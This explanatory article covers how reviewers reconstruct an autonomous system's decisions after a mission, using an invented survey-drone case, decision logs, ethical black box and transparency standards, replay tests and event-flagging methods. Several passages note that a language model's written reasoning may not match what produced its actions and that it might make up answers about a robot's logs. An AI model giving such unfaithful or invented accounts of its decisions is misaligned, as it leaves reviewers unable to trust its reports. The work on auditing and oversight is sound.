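# Explaining an autonomous system's decisions after a mission: analytic tools, AI summaries and tests of faithfulness

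## What a reviewer needs to know after an autonomous mission

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some time without a person approving each one. Examples include survey drones, household robots, computer-controlled units in military simulations, programs that play strategy games, and language models that work through tasks by calling other software. After the task is over, a person called the reviewer often has to work out what the system did and why, because something went wrong or to decide whether to send it out again. The reviewer works from the mission record, which is everything the system stored during the mission: inputs, internal states, options, actions, messages and video.

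The decision-maker is the software that chose the actions, and a decision point is a moment when it chose among available actions. A good record usually establishes which action the decision-maker took, but much less often what caused it to take that action. A fluent explanation can hide the fact that the cause hasn't been established.

In an invented case, a survey drone has orders to follow vessel A, but at minute 31 it leaves A to inspect vessel B. The log for that moment contains a battery charge of 38%, a radio link quality of 0.4, and a wind speed of 9 m/s. It also contains a score of 0.71 for B being the vessel of interest, produced by a classifier (software that sorts sensor data into categories). The drone could have stayed with A, gone to B, or returned.

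### Who reviews, and what they ask

Several groups might want to examine that flight. *IEEE P7001*, a 2021 paper on what was then a draft standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, lists users, bystanders, the general public, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses. An organisation that flies drones would add its own engineers, who have to fix the software, and the commander responsible for the mission.

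*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022), an ethics analysis for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, points out that an operator wants answers while using the system, whereas lawyers extract their explanations afterwards and may need a different format. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), after an accident that involves a robot's ethics, lawyers need the data from its onboard recorder and an understanding of how it reaches ethical decisions. It adds that the manufacturer may regard the decision-making process as proprietary.

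Reviewers of the drone's mission would ask roughly these questions. What happened at minute 31? Why did the drone go to B instead of staying with A or returning? Did its orders, or a person, authorise it to leave? Would it do the same again? *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, a survey of the field by Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), describes a robot's debriefing in similar terms. It says that a robot back from an exploration task should state the alternatives it considered while planning, report which actions it took and why, and explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted.

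Most research on explaining robots concentrates on why-questions, but there is some evidence that ordinary users care more about other questions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos of household robots at work, along with written lists of chores that a robot had done while its owner was out, and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want to ask. The largest share, 21.4%, were about simple details of what the robot did. Participants gave the highest importance ratings to questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical situations and how it makes sure that its actions are correct. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories. Self-described novices asked more about plain facts, while people who knew robots asked more about difficult situations and how the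 robot makes decisions.

Nobody in that study was investigating an accident, and a board of inquiry would probably rate "why" much higher. But the ranking makes sense for someone deciding whether to launch the drone again, because the reason it left A matters to them mainly for predicting what it will do next time.

A logged approval does not prove that the person knew what they were approving. Gaetjens and her co-authors based their analysis on Allied IMPACT, a research prototype with which a single operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise. One such vehicle normally needs a team of about four, so an operator managing 17 will presumably learn of some decisions only from the record. Before a weapon release, the prototype takes the operator through nine steps, one of which a human authority has to approve. That approval should be clear in the log, but operators in the exercise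 said they could not always tell which of several engagements the tool was referring to.

This matters for assigning blame as well as for repair. Gaetjens and colleagues ask how much an authorising officer must know about the origin of a machine's recommendation before it is reasonable to hold that officer accountable, and whether engineers and designers should share the responsibility. They warn against turning people into "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for machine behaviour they had little control over. In a UK government concept note of May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle say it is unclear who takes responsibility for the results of an AI model's errors.

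### The after-action review

Armies have an established way to answer such questions about people. *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (U.S. Army, 2013) describes the after-action review as a professional discussion through which soldiers discover for themselves what happened and how to do better. In four steps, a facilitator and the participants go over what was supposed to happen, establish what did happen, determine what was right or wrong with it, and work out how to do the task differently next time. At squad and platoon level, everyone attends. A platoon's review takes 30 to 45 minutes and a battalion's about two hours. Formal reviews need a prepared site and weeks of planning, but informal ones need almost nothing. In the guide's example, a squad leader goes over a skirmish using pinecones to represent the squad members.

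The practice is still in use. In *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), the U.S. Army announced a new manual that covers reviews in both combat and training, as well as follow-up such as immediate retraining or a change to standard procedures.

The after action review is relevant to autonomous systems because of where it gets its answers about what happened and why. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) traces the method to the 1970s, when it replaced the "performance critique". In the older method, umpires estimated the outcome of a mock assault from factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise, and the senior umpire then lectured the troops on their mistakes. Soldiers resented these critiques and often did not believe them. The Army's researchers first found better evidence of what happened. In a 1973 system,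 each soldier wore a numbered helmet and carried a rifle with a telescope. To "hit" an opponent, he read the opponent's helmet number, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. Lasers later did the same job. The researchers also had the participants, including those who had played the enemy, join the exercise's leaders in explaining why things happened.

A fictional case in the same report shows why both instruments and discussion are necessary. One tank platoon fails to give covering fire, and the enemy destroys a second platoon as it crosses open ground. The instruments can establish these events, but only discussion reveals that the first platoon had reached its position late, which is the problem the unit can fix.

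An autonomous system can log its mission continuously, so a reviewer may have plenty of evidence of what happened. But software made the decisions, and a reviewer can't question flight software the way they would question a platoon leader. A language model can answer questions, but that creates a different problem. Soldiers can also be wrong about their own reasons, so the Army collects as many perspectives as it can. To find out why software made a decision, the reviewer has to look for evidence in the software itself.

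Military teams typically trace an error to perception, decision-making or execution, according to *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024), which adapts their review procedure for teams of people and AI agents. Reviewers of an autonomous mission can easily do the same. If vessel B turns out to be a fishing boat of no interest, the drone's error began in perception. If B was the vessel of interest but the orders required the drone to stay with A regardless, the classifier was correct and the error was in the decision, which would need a quite different repair.

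### What each kind of decision-maker leaves to inspect

How much a reviewer can recover depends heavily on what sort of software made the choice. Four kinds cover most cases.

The simplest decision-making software follows a set of rules. A programmer writes conditions, and the software takes the action attached to whichever condition holds. Gu and colleagues built an assistant of this type that helps a human player build a house in the video game Minecraft. It runs on a decision tree, a branching series of tests, divided into five phases that follow the construction. At each event the log stores the current phase, the active branches and the node that the software selected, so a reviewer can trace the path from the situation to the action by hand.

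A planner uses a model of the world to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It can record the plan, the conditions expected along the way and, if the engineers chose to store them, the rejected alternatives. When Allied IMPACT assigns a vehicle to a task, for instance, the operator can look up why it chose that vehicle and how it rated the others, which directly addresses why it didn't choose another. Sado and colleagues also describe agents whose designers represent beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly in the software. A program can use a log of those states to identify the belief and the goal behind an action, although not every item it could select helps the reader.

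A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, trained to turn observations into actions. Many come from reinforcement learning, in which the software improves by trial and reward. In the common "model-free" form, the policy has no explicit model of the world and picks one action at a time, so there is no plan to recover. The reviewer has the inputs, the outputs, perhaps a score for each available action, and many numerical weights that a person can't interpret by reading them. According to the UK government note, even users with access to a system's source code or model structure may be unable to predict its outputs.

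The last kind, the language-model agent, leaves the most readable record. The second assistant in the Minecraft work uses ChatGPT to turn a player's instruction into calls to a library of ready-made skills. If it has no skill for the job, it writes new code, and afterwards it replies to the player. A reviewer of such an agent may have the instruction, the calls, the code and the reply, and with many agents also a written statement of the agent's reasoning. That statement is another output of the neural network that made the choice, so it may or may not match what produced the action, even though it resembles the testimony that the after-action review depends on.

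Real machines often combine these. In the invented drone, at least the classifier looks learned, and it passes a score to whatever made the choice. If that choice followed from a legible rule, the reviewer could explain why a score of 0.71 sent the drone to B and still not know why B scored 0.71.

### Accurate, plausible, faithful

The morning after a mission, a reviewer might read, "At minute 31 the drone left vessel A for vessel B because its classifier scored B at 0.71 as the vessel of interest." If the time, vessels and score are all correct, the sentence has factual accuracy, which means that what it says happened matches the mission record.

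The reason an explanation gives can be wrong even when every detail that the log can confirm is true. Suppose the weak radio link decided the choice, and the drone would have gone to B even at a much lower score. Then an explanation that cited the score would give the wrong reason, even with the score reported correctly. In that case, an explanation that blamed the radio link but gave its quality as 0.6 would have the right reason and a wrong number, and it would probably convince fewer people.

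The standard terms for the other two qualities, plausibility and faithfulness, come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For a mission, this means whether the reasons given are the ones that produced the decision. Their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. Sun's Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still uses both terms and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do their task.

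A reviewer can easily confuse a good reason for a decision with the system's actual reason. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, who warns that a correct argument for solving the task is independent of how the model made its decision. For example, a high classifier score is an excellent reason to inspect vessel B, and it would be one even if the drone's software had not used the score at all.

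Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An obviously bad explanation would have put the judge on guard. Language models make convincing text easy to produce, and Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model answering questions about a robot without access to its logs might make up the answers.

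Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even an experienced reviewer cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. People who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation, so human judges measure only its plausibility. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help people perform better. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works. Claims that software is transparent by design also need to be verified. They cite attention weights, the internal scores by which a language model weighs different words, as a case where researchers first accepted such a claim and later came to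 doubt it.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read must leave out some of what the model did, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input for which the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and kinds of input. A method might explain the drone's choices reliably when the radio link is strong but fail when the link is weak. A reviewer looking at minute 31, when link quality was 0.4, would need to know that before relying on the explanation.

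## What to record during the mission

A reviewer's conclusions about minute 31 have to rest on what the drone stored at that minute. The log entries given so far describe the drone's situation, but not how the software rated the alternatives, which version was running, or whether anyone had sent it a command.

A fuller record of the same decision might look like the one below. In this example, a planner chose the drone's actions by simulating 300 continuations of each option with random gusts of wind and taking the option with the highest average score.

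| Field | Entry for decision 9,337 |
|---|---|
| Time | 31 min 7.4 s on the drone's clock, 31 min 7.5 s on the recorder's |
| Inputs as received | Battery 38%, link quality 0.4, wind 9 m/s, score of 0.71 for vessel B, camera frame 18,674 |
| Internal state | Current task "follow A"; estimated position of A, 0.8 s old |
| Options and scores | Stay with A 0.58, go to B 0.64, return 0.31 |
| Chosen action | Go to B; new waypoint sent to the autopilot |
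| Versions | Flight software 4.2.1; fingerprints of the classifier's weights and the configuration file |
| Random seed | 20817, fresh for this decision |
| Human commands | "Follow A" at 2 min 10 s; none since |

The recorded inputs have to be the ones that reached the decision-maker. Video from a nearby patrol boat might show that B was a fishing boat, but the drone's classifier worked from frame 18,674, which may have been out of focus. Without that frame and the classifier's score for it, a reviewer can't tell whether the error was in perception or in the decision.

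Internal state is what the software carried over from earlier moments. For example, the rule-based Minecraft assistant that Gu and colleagues built infers what the human player is doing from where the player stands, and adapts its behavior accordingly. If the assistant fetched the wrong material and the log lacked that inference, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the assistant had misjudged what the player was doing or had judged it correctly and responded badly.

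The options and scores show why the drone didn't stay with A. Going to B won by only 0.06, so a small change in some input might have reversed the choice. The list also distinguishes an option the planner rejected from one it never considered. If "return" were missing, the engineers would look for the fault in the code that generates options, not the scoring.

The log should include an entry for human commands even when there are none to report. An entry of "None since" lets a reviewer conclude that no order to leave A reached the drone. Without that entry, a command may have arrived but not been recorded.

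Without the versions, nobody can rerun the decision or tell whether a recent update has already fixed the fault. People may also misread the log, because logs keep changing with software updates and configuration changes, as Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers on analysing software logs with language models. The language-model assistant in the Minecraft work writes code during the game, which no version number fixed before the mission can cover, so the log must include the code itself.

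These records take little space. At 5 decisions a second and 2 kB per decision, a two-hour flight produces 36,000 records, or 72 MB.

### What a recorder can capture from outside

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 parameters. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed the equivalent for robots, a device that continuously records sensor data and relevant internal states. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* applied the idea to robots that reason about ethics and proposed that the recorder keep the successive states of that reasoning in the moments before an accident. It left open which data to record, how often, and over what period.

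Winfield's group then built and tested recorders for several robots, including the e-puck and the MIRO, as he recounts in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) defines the standard field by field for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. An operational record can hold sensor readings, camera frames, sound, text commands and replies, battery level and Wi-Fi strength. For each motor, it can hold both the position the controller commanded and the position the motor reached. The two values help to locate a fault, since a wheel that turned the wrong way despite a correct command suggests that execution failed.

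A recorder attached to the sensors and motors can collect most of that without help from the decision-making software. It can't collect the options, the scores or the planner's internal state, which exist only inside that software. The draft's only field for decisions holds a four-digit code followed by a text string giving the reason, and both must come from the robot's own software. Both the field and the reason within it are optional. The draft has no dedicated field for rejected options, scores or a random seed, although manufacturers can define extra fields.

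In the draft's sample record, a wheeled robot turns left and logs "obstacle detected" as its reason. Infrared sensors 6 and 7 read 0.23 and 0.15, while the other six read 0.05, so there was probably something on the robot's right. But the readings would be the same if the robot had turned left for another reason while an obstacle happened to be there. How far to trust the string depends on where the programmer put the code that writes it. If that code is inside the rule that turns the robot, the string appears only when the rule fires. If a separate routine composes the string afterwards from the sensor readings, it is a guess. Similarly, option scores are good evidence when the software logs the same numbers it compared, and much weaker evidence when it recalculates them for the log.

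*IEEE P7001*, the draft transparency standard, makes a similar distinction in its levels for accident investigators. In the abbreviated version for robots, level 1 requires a recording device that can play back the robot's surroundings. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, which an outside recorder could provide. Level 3 also requires the log to follow an existing standard and include high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. According to the paper, logging reasons requires access to internal processes that a robot's programming interface doesn't normally expose. The standard's working group also debated whether such context was desirable, since a system's interpretation of events could introduce errors or bias.

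A manufacturer could comply with that draft and still provide nothing useful to an investigator. Compliance requires only level 1 for one group of stakeholders, and level 1 for end users is a user manual. The paper warns that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, and recommends that manufacturers report a level for each group. In its worked example, an invented company making vacuum cleaners for hospitals stops at level 3 because the robot has few behaviors and doesn't learn. The survey drone has a learned classifier and its mission can go wrong in more ways, so by the same reasoning its makers should aim for level 4.

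The finished text, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), keeps the five levels for each group. The standards body's announcement, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* (IEEE SA), illustrates the need for the standard with driverless cars, whose simple event recorders gave investigators data on what had gone wrong but not on why.

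### What US military rules require

The main text on autonomy in American weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09 (2023). It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the consequences of an unintended engagement. It doesn't specify which fields to log, how often to log them or how long to keep them. If an armed version of the drone didn't log option scores, whether it complied would depend on what the officials reviewing the design thought appropriate. The 2012 version, DoD (2012), had a narrower requirement that the operator's interface "provide traceable feedback on system status", which concerns what an operator sees during the mission more than what a reviewer finds afterwards.

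The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) described the 2023 text as current, and the update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* appeared in July. The deadline passed in early September with no news report of a new directive, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The Just Security article also says it's unclear how the directive's definitions would classify AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. A reviewer of such an agent may therefore not be able to rely on the directive for a usable log.

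According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a more recent Pentagon instruction took effect on 8 September 2026 and requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If a language model had helped write the drone's planner, the team would have to record which one. But the requirement, as MeriTalk quotes it, covers software development, so it wouldn't oblige anyone to log which classifier the drone was running at minute 31.

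### How often to write

Software can write a record at fixed intervals, when something happens, or whenever a stored value changes. Winfield and colleagues suggest default settings that combine the first two, logging motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds, camera images every 10 seconds or less often, and user commands when they arrive.

Recording at fixed intervals makes gaps obvious. If an entry is due every 2 seconds and none appears for 10, the recorder failed. But a 2-second interval would keep only one in ten of the drone's decisions, reducing the record from 72 MB to 7.2 MB, and decision 9,337 would be lost. The reviewer would see the drone following A at 31 min 6 s and heading for B at 31 min 8 s. They would have the inputs for both of those moments, but not for the moment in between when the drone chose B.

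Gu and colleagues log events instead of regular samples, to keep the data file easier to analyse. The events are mostly changes in an agent's position, inventory, action or other state. They also record video from both players' viewpoints and from above. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as an event, and a decision to carry on as before usually won't count. The drone's log would then leave out its thousands of earlier decisions to stay with A, the ones a reviewer most needs to compare with the decision to leave.

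Logging only changed values also saves space, but to reconstruct any moment the reviewer has to carry forward the last logged value of everything else. If an entry is lost, the reconstruction is wrong until the next entry for that value. Sensor readings also fluctuate constantly, so engineers usually set a minimum change to log, which can hide a change that mattered. Suppose the minimum is 0.05 and the score for B rises from 0.69 to 0.71. The log still shows 0.69. If the software had a rule to inspect any vessel scoring above 0.70, the drone would inspect B and seem to the reviewer to have broken the rule.

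At 72 MB, there's little reason to accept any of these losses. The drone can log every decision in full, and software can extract a short list of events after landing. The choice matters more for images. The draft recorder standard's timing example uses camera frames of 307,200 bytes. Saving one such frame with every decision would take about 11 GB over two hours, against 221 MB for one every 10 seconds. A memory card can hold either amount, but sending the first by radio would require about 12 megabits a second, which is too much for a weak link.

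### How records get lost or become misleading

Radio is a poor way to preserve a record. Entries sent to the ground are most likely to be lost when the link is bad, and at minute 31 its quality was 0.4. If the weak link made the drone leave A, it might also have kept the evidence from reaching the ground. The drone should store its own copy and number the entries, so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. Both the drone and the ground station should log commands, because an operator may have sent "stay with A" and have a ground log to prove it, while the drone's log correctly shows that nothing arrived.

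Comparing two such logs requires clocks that agree. A clock that runs fast by 50 parts per million gains 0.36 seconds in two hours. That is nearly the time of two decisions, and it can reverse the apparent order of a command and the choice it was meant to prevent. The draft standard requires each operational record to include the robot's time as well as the recorder's, in case they differ, but its own sample record omits the robot's time. In its timing example, a "Run" command sits between entries stamped 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but is stamped 08:40:27.1, the same as an earlier "Halt". That is presumably a copying error, but in a real log, a reviewer who sorted the entries by time couldn't tell which command came last. Entry numbers would settle the order within one machine's log, but to align the logs of two machines, both have to record their own time for some shared signal.

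Storage can also run out, and the draft has the recorder overwrite its oldest entries when it does. The default rates produce six entries every 10 seconds, so a store with room for 400, the number in the draft's sample, would hold about 11 minutes. By the end of a two-hour flight, the entries from minute 31 would have been overwritten. A robot that keeps working after an accident will also eventually overwrite its record of the accident, so someone has to size the store for the longest mission and stop the overwriting when something goes wrong.

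The draft oddly requires the recorder's name and version but makes the robot's version optional. It also allows only one record of this general information per recorder. If engineers update the robot between two flights and the store holds entries from both, a reviewer can't tell from that record which software version produced which entries.

### When a replay reproduces the decision

The best test of a record is to rerun the decision from it and check whether the system produces the same action. This requires the same inputs, internal state, software, model weights, configuration and random numbers.

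Programs usually get their random numbers from a generator that produces a fixed sequence from a starting number, the seed. A seed set once at take-off is fragile. By decision 9,337 the planner would have simulated more than 8 million continuations, and one extra draw by another part of the software would shift every number after it. The invented record therefore has a fresh seed for each decision.

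A missing seed matters more when the choice was close. If the scores of individual continuations have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 300 has a standard error of 0.4/√300, or about 0.023, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 0.033. The recorded margin between B and A was 0.06, or 1.8 times the standard error of the difference. If 0.06 is also the true margin, about 3% of replays with a new seed would keep the drone with A.

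Replays can fail even with the right seed. A planner that searches until a time limit will get further on a faster computer, so the log should include how many continuations it completed. Messages from different sensors may arrive in a different order. The results of computer arithmetic also depend slightly on the order of operations. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors that split a long sum into parallel parts may add them in a different order each time, which can occasionally change which option is chosen when two are almost tied. The problem is worse for language-model agents that call a model on another company's servers. If the company changes or withdraws the model, the transcript may be all that anyone can recover.

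Engineers can find most of these faults before they matter by replaying every decision from an ordinary test flight and counting the mismatches. Experiments on a decision are less reliable if its outcome varies between identical replays. If the drone stays with A in 3% of identical replays, a reviewer who lowers the classifier score and sees the drone stay with A in a single run with a new seed can't be sure that the lower score was the cause.

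## Rebuilding the timeline and choosing which decisions to review

The survey drone produces 36,000 decision records in a two-hour flight, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need 100 hours. Software therefore has to select a list short enough for someone to examine in a morning. Reviewers will probably miss a fault that is left off the list, however good the later explanations are.

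The work starts with a timeline. A program lines up the clocks in the drone's and ground station's logs and merges their orders, inputs, choices and results into one sequence. It can then combine consecutive records in which the drone chose the same action. The drone received its order to follow A at 2 min 10 s and turned towards B at 31 min 7.4 s, so nearly 8,700 decisions to follow A become a single entry. This might leave a few dozen entries for the whole flight.

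That list of changes is a sensible first page, but it hides every mistake in which the system continued when it should have changed course. If the drone should have turned back from a squall at minute 60 but flew on, its action didn't change, so minute 60 falls inside a long entry. Event rules, formal checks, anomaly detection and importance scores can each recover some of what the list hides.

### Event rules

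The simplest approach is for a programmer to decide in advance which kinds of event to review. This is how the review tool worked in Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game described in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). According to *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006), van Lent and his colleagues coined the term "explainable artificial intelligence" to describe what the tool did.

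The player is a captain who commands about 120 simulated soldiers in urban combat. The captain gives each platoon a task, such as clearing a building, and the software divides it into smaller tasks for squads and four-soldier fire teams. A mission lasts 30 minutes to two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of records of shots fired, units formed or altered, and tasks assigned or updated. The record of each new task identifies the larger task it came from, so a program can trace a fire team's task in one room back to the captain's order.

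After the mission, the tool reads the whole log and marks nine kinds of event on a timeline. Six are deaths and injuries, marked separately for friendly soldiers, enemies and civilians. The other three are a friendly unit's first contact with the enemy, the start of a platoon's task and the completion of that task. The player can jump from a mark to a replay of that moment.

Most of these are outcomes, and the decision behind an outcome may have come much earlier. The definitions also leave gaps. "First contact" means the first time a unit's soldiers fire on the enemy, so a platoon that sees the enemy and holds its fire gets no mark. A platoon that abandons its task also gets no mark, although the software can make a platoon do this when casualties are too heavy.

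Clicking on a friendly soldier in the replay opens a menu of five questions about the platoon's task, progress, organisation, casualties and ammunition. The tool answers by filling in a sentence template from the log. The fixed menu guarantees that the tool has an answer, but it includes no why-questions. The software simply carried out its task descriptions, which didn't include the reason for securing a building's perimeter before the assault.

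Early versions also explained the behavior of squads and fire teams. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep the captain's attention on the platoons and partly because they exposed behavior that departed from Army doctrine. The experts had disagreed about how to interpret the doctrine, and the schedule was tight. Van Lent and colleagues say the departures weren't apparent to someone watching the game's soldiers. In a 2003 Army evaluation, 88% of the soldiers who took part rated the game's fidelity "excellent" or "adequate", but the results didn't cover the explanations. Removing them is defensible for a captain learning to command platoons, but a reviewer deciding whether to trust the software would want them.

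Which events to flag depends on the application. When Core and colleagues built a successor for another military simulation, they highlighted moments when a unit fired its weapon, began a task, got halfway through it or completed it. They called this definition a placeholder that experts would have to refine.

More specific rules can flag a dangerous situation before it causes harm. *Automatic Causal Explanation Analysis for Combined Arms Training AAR* (Jensen, Chen and Nolan, 2005) describes a tool for US Marine Corps exercises. In its example, artillery has a minimum safe distance of 1,000 metres. When a fire mission begins, the tool checks where friendly units are and flags a tank platoon inside that radius even if no shell lands near it. A second set of rules then searches for the cause, for instance by checking the radio traffic for an approval from the right officer. Finding the word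 "approved" isn't enough, because a controller may only be asking whether the mission is approved.

The tool checked the units' regular position updates as the exercise ran but didn't keep them in its database, so a better rule written the next day couldn't have been applied to them. An engineer who has the drone's full log can write a new rule after landing and run it over every earlier flight.

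Jensen and colleagues also warn that the critical point in an exercise is sometimes the absence of an event. A rule triggered only by events can't flag a report that never came, unless the rule includes a deadline.

### Requirements with deadlines

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on values that change over time. Suppose the drone's operators require it to report within 10 seconds whenever it leaves A without an order. For a two-hour flight, with times in seconds, the requirement is:

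□[0, 7200] ( left A without an order → ◇[0, 10] report sent )

The square means "at every moment in this window", the diamond means "at some moment in this window", and the arrow means "if the first part is true, the second must be too". The 10-second window starts at the moment the program is checking.

For most of the flight before minute 31, the drone hasn't left A, so the requirement holds automatically. At 31 min 7.4 s the drone leaves, and the program checks for a report sent by 31 min 17.4 s. If the report went out at 31 min 21.0 s, it was 3.6 seconds late, and the program flags the moment the drone left. If the log had stopped at 31 min 12 s with no report, the correct result would be "unknown".

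The logic can also measure how narrowly a flight met a requirement. If the battery must stay above 25%, the margin is the lowest reading minus 25. A flight whose battery fell to 26% passes by one percentage point, and a reviewer may want to examine that flight along with the failures.

The result depends on how the engineers define each condition. If the radio link is weak, the drone might send a report on time without anyone receiving it. The drone would meet the requirement above, but would fail one that required the report to reach the ground. If "left A" means that the drone changed its task label, the check will miss a drone that drifts away while its label still reads "follow A".

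*LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) combines such rules with a language model and has had a substantial test, though on emergency calls rather than autonomous systems. In Nashville, staff review only 3.32% of emergency calls by hand, at an average of 11.5 minutes each. Chen and colleagues worked with the city's experts to turn its call-taking manuals into 2,215 requirements. For example, if a snake has bitten someone, the call-taker must tell the caller not to raise the limb. The language model answers small questions about the transcript, such as whether the caller reported a snake, and the logic combines the answers. When the conditions for a requirement don't hold, the system skips it.

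The researchers compared this with language models that filled in the whole review form more directly. The table shows results on 1,244 real calls. A form counted as correct only if every check on it was right. The F1 score combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 100.

| Method | F1 score for whole forms |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the form | 10.54 |
| GPT-4o, with passages retrieved from the manuals | 17.23 |
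| GPT-4o, with retrieval, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning | 58.91 |
| DeepSeek-r1, a reasoning model | 60.50 |
| OpenAI o1, a reasoning model | 63.74 |
| LogiDebrief using GPT-4o | 94.33 |

The difference was much smaller on individual checks, where the best-equipped GPT-4o baseline scored about 88 and LogiDebrief scored 94 to 96, but small errors add up over a form. LogiDebrief's performance also depended heavily on its language model. It scored only 58.80 with Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, so the logic couldn't make up for errors in interpreting the call.

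Professional call-takers make few mistakes, so the real calls are a weak test of whether the system can find errors. Chen and colleagues therefore also generated 13,200 simulated calls in which scripted call-takers were given only 25%, 50% or 75% of the requirements. The GPT-4o version scored between 94 and 95 on whole forms at all three levels.

A drone's log is mostly numbers and labels, so a program could check most conditions without a language model. Writing the requirements would be harder. Nashville had detailed manuals to start from, whereas a new survey drone might have a few pages of orders. A foolish decision that nobody thought to prohibit would pass every check.

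### Unusual moments

In anomaly detection, a program learns what ordinary flights look like and flags departures from them, so nobody has to specify the fault in advance. The simplest version calculates how many standard deviations a reading is from its usual value. If link quality at this range has averaged 0.8 on earlier flights, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reading of 0.4 at minute 31 is four standard deviations low. More elaborate versions learn which log entries normally follow one another and flag unlikely sequences, such as a change of target with no preceding command.

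Most of the relevant research concerns ordinary software. In the review by Ma and colleagues, about two-thirds of the work on analysing logs with language models is on anomaly detection or log parsing, which converts raw messages into structured records. The review excludes studies based only on sensor telemetry, which makes up much of a drone's record, but the difficulties it describes probably apply to drones too. Engineers have few labelled examples of faults to learn from, and the most useful entries are often rare and hard to find among routine messages.

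False alarms are a serious problem when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of the drone's 36,000 decisions were faulty, and a detector catches 8 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the sound ones. The reviewer gets about 368 flags, of which 360 are false. Grouping neighbouring flags would shorten the list, but most groups would still have harmless causes, such as a gust of wind or an unfamiliar stretch of coast.

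The detector also tends to miss faults that the drone has always had. If the classifier has mistaken fishing boats for vessels of interest on every flight, the detector has learned to treat that mistake as normal. An update that fixes the classifier could then trigger dozens of flags on the next flight.

### How much was at stake

Importance scores use the decision-maker's own estimates. Many learned policies assign each action a value, the total future reward expected after taking it. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) measures the importance of a moment as the value of the best available action minus the value of the worst. *I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its highway exit, which is an important moment because staying on the highway would mean a long detour.

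The drone's planner scores each option by simulating what would follow, so its scores can serve as the values. Because single scores are noisy, the table averages them over minute 12 and over the part of minute 31 after the drone turned towards B. At minute 12, A was at anchor and the battery was nearly full, so the drone could easily have undone a poor choice.

| | Minute 12 | Minute 31 |
|---|---|---|
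| Values, best to worst | Stay with A 0.60, go to B 0.58, return 0.57 | Go to B 0.63, stay with A 0.55, return 0.20 |
| Best minus worst | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Best minus second-best | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Minute 31 ranks far ahead on the difference between the best and worst options. The difference between the top two options shows how close the drone came to choosing differently. That difference was smaller at minute 12, but the choice there mattered little. A reviewer could first discard moments with little at stake, then sort the rest by the gap between the top two, smallest first. Minute 31 would rank high on that list because the worst option was much worse than the best and the runner-up wasn't far behind. The single decision at which the drone turned, number 9,337, shows a similar pattern, with a difference of 0.33 between best and worst and 0.06 between the top two.

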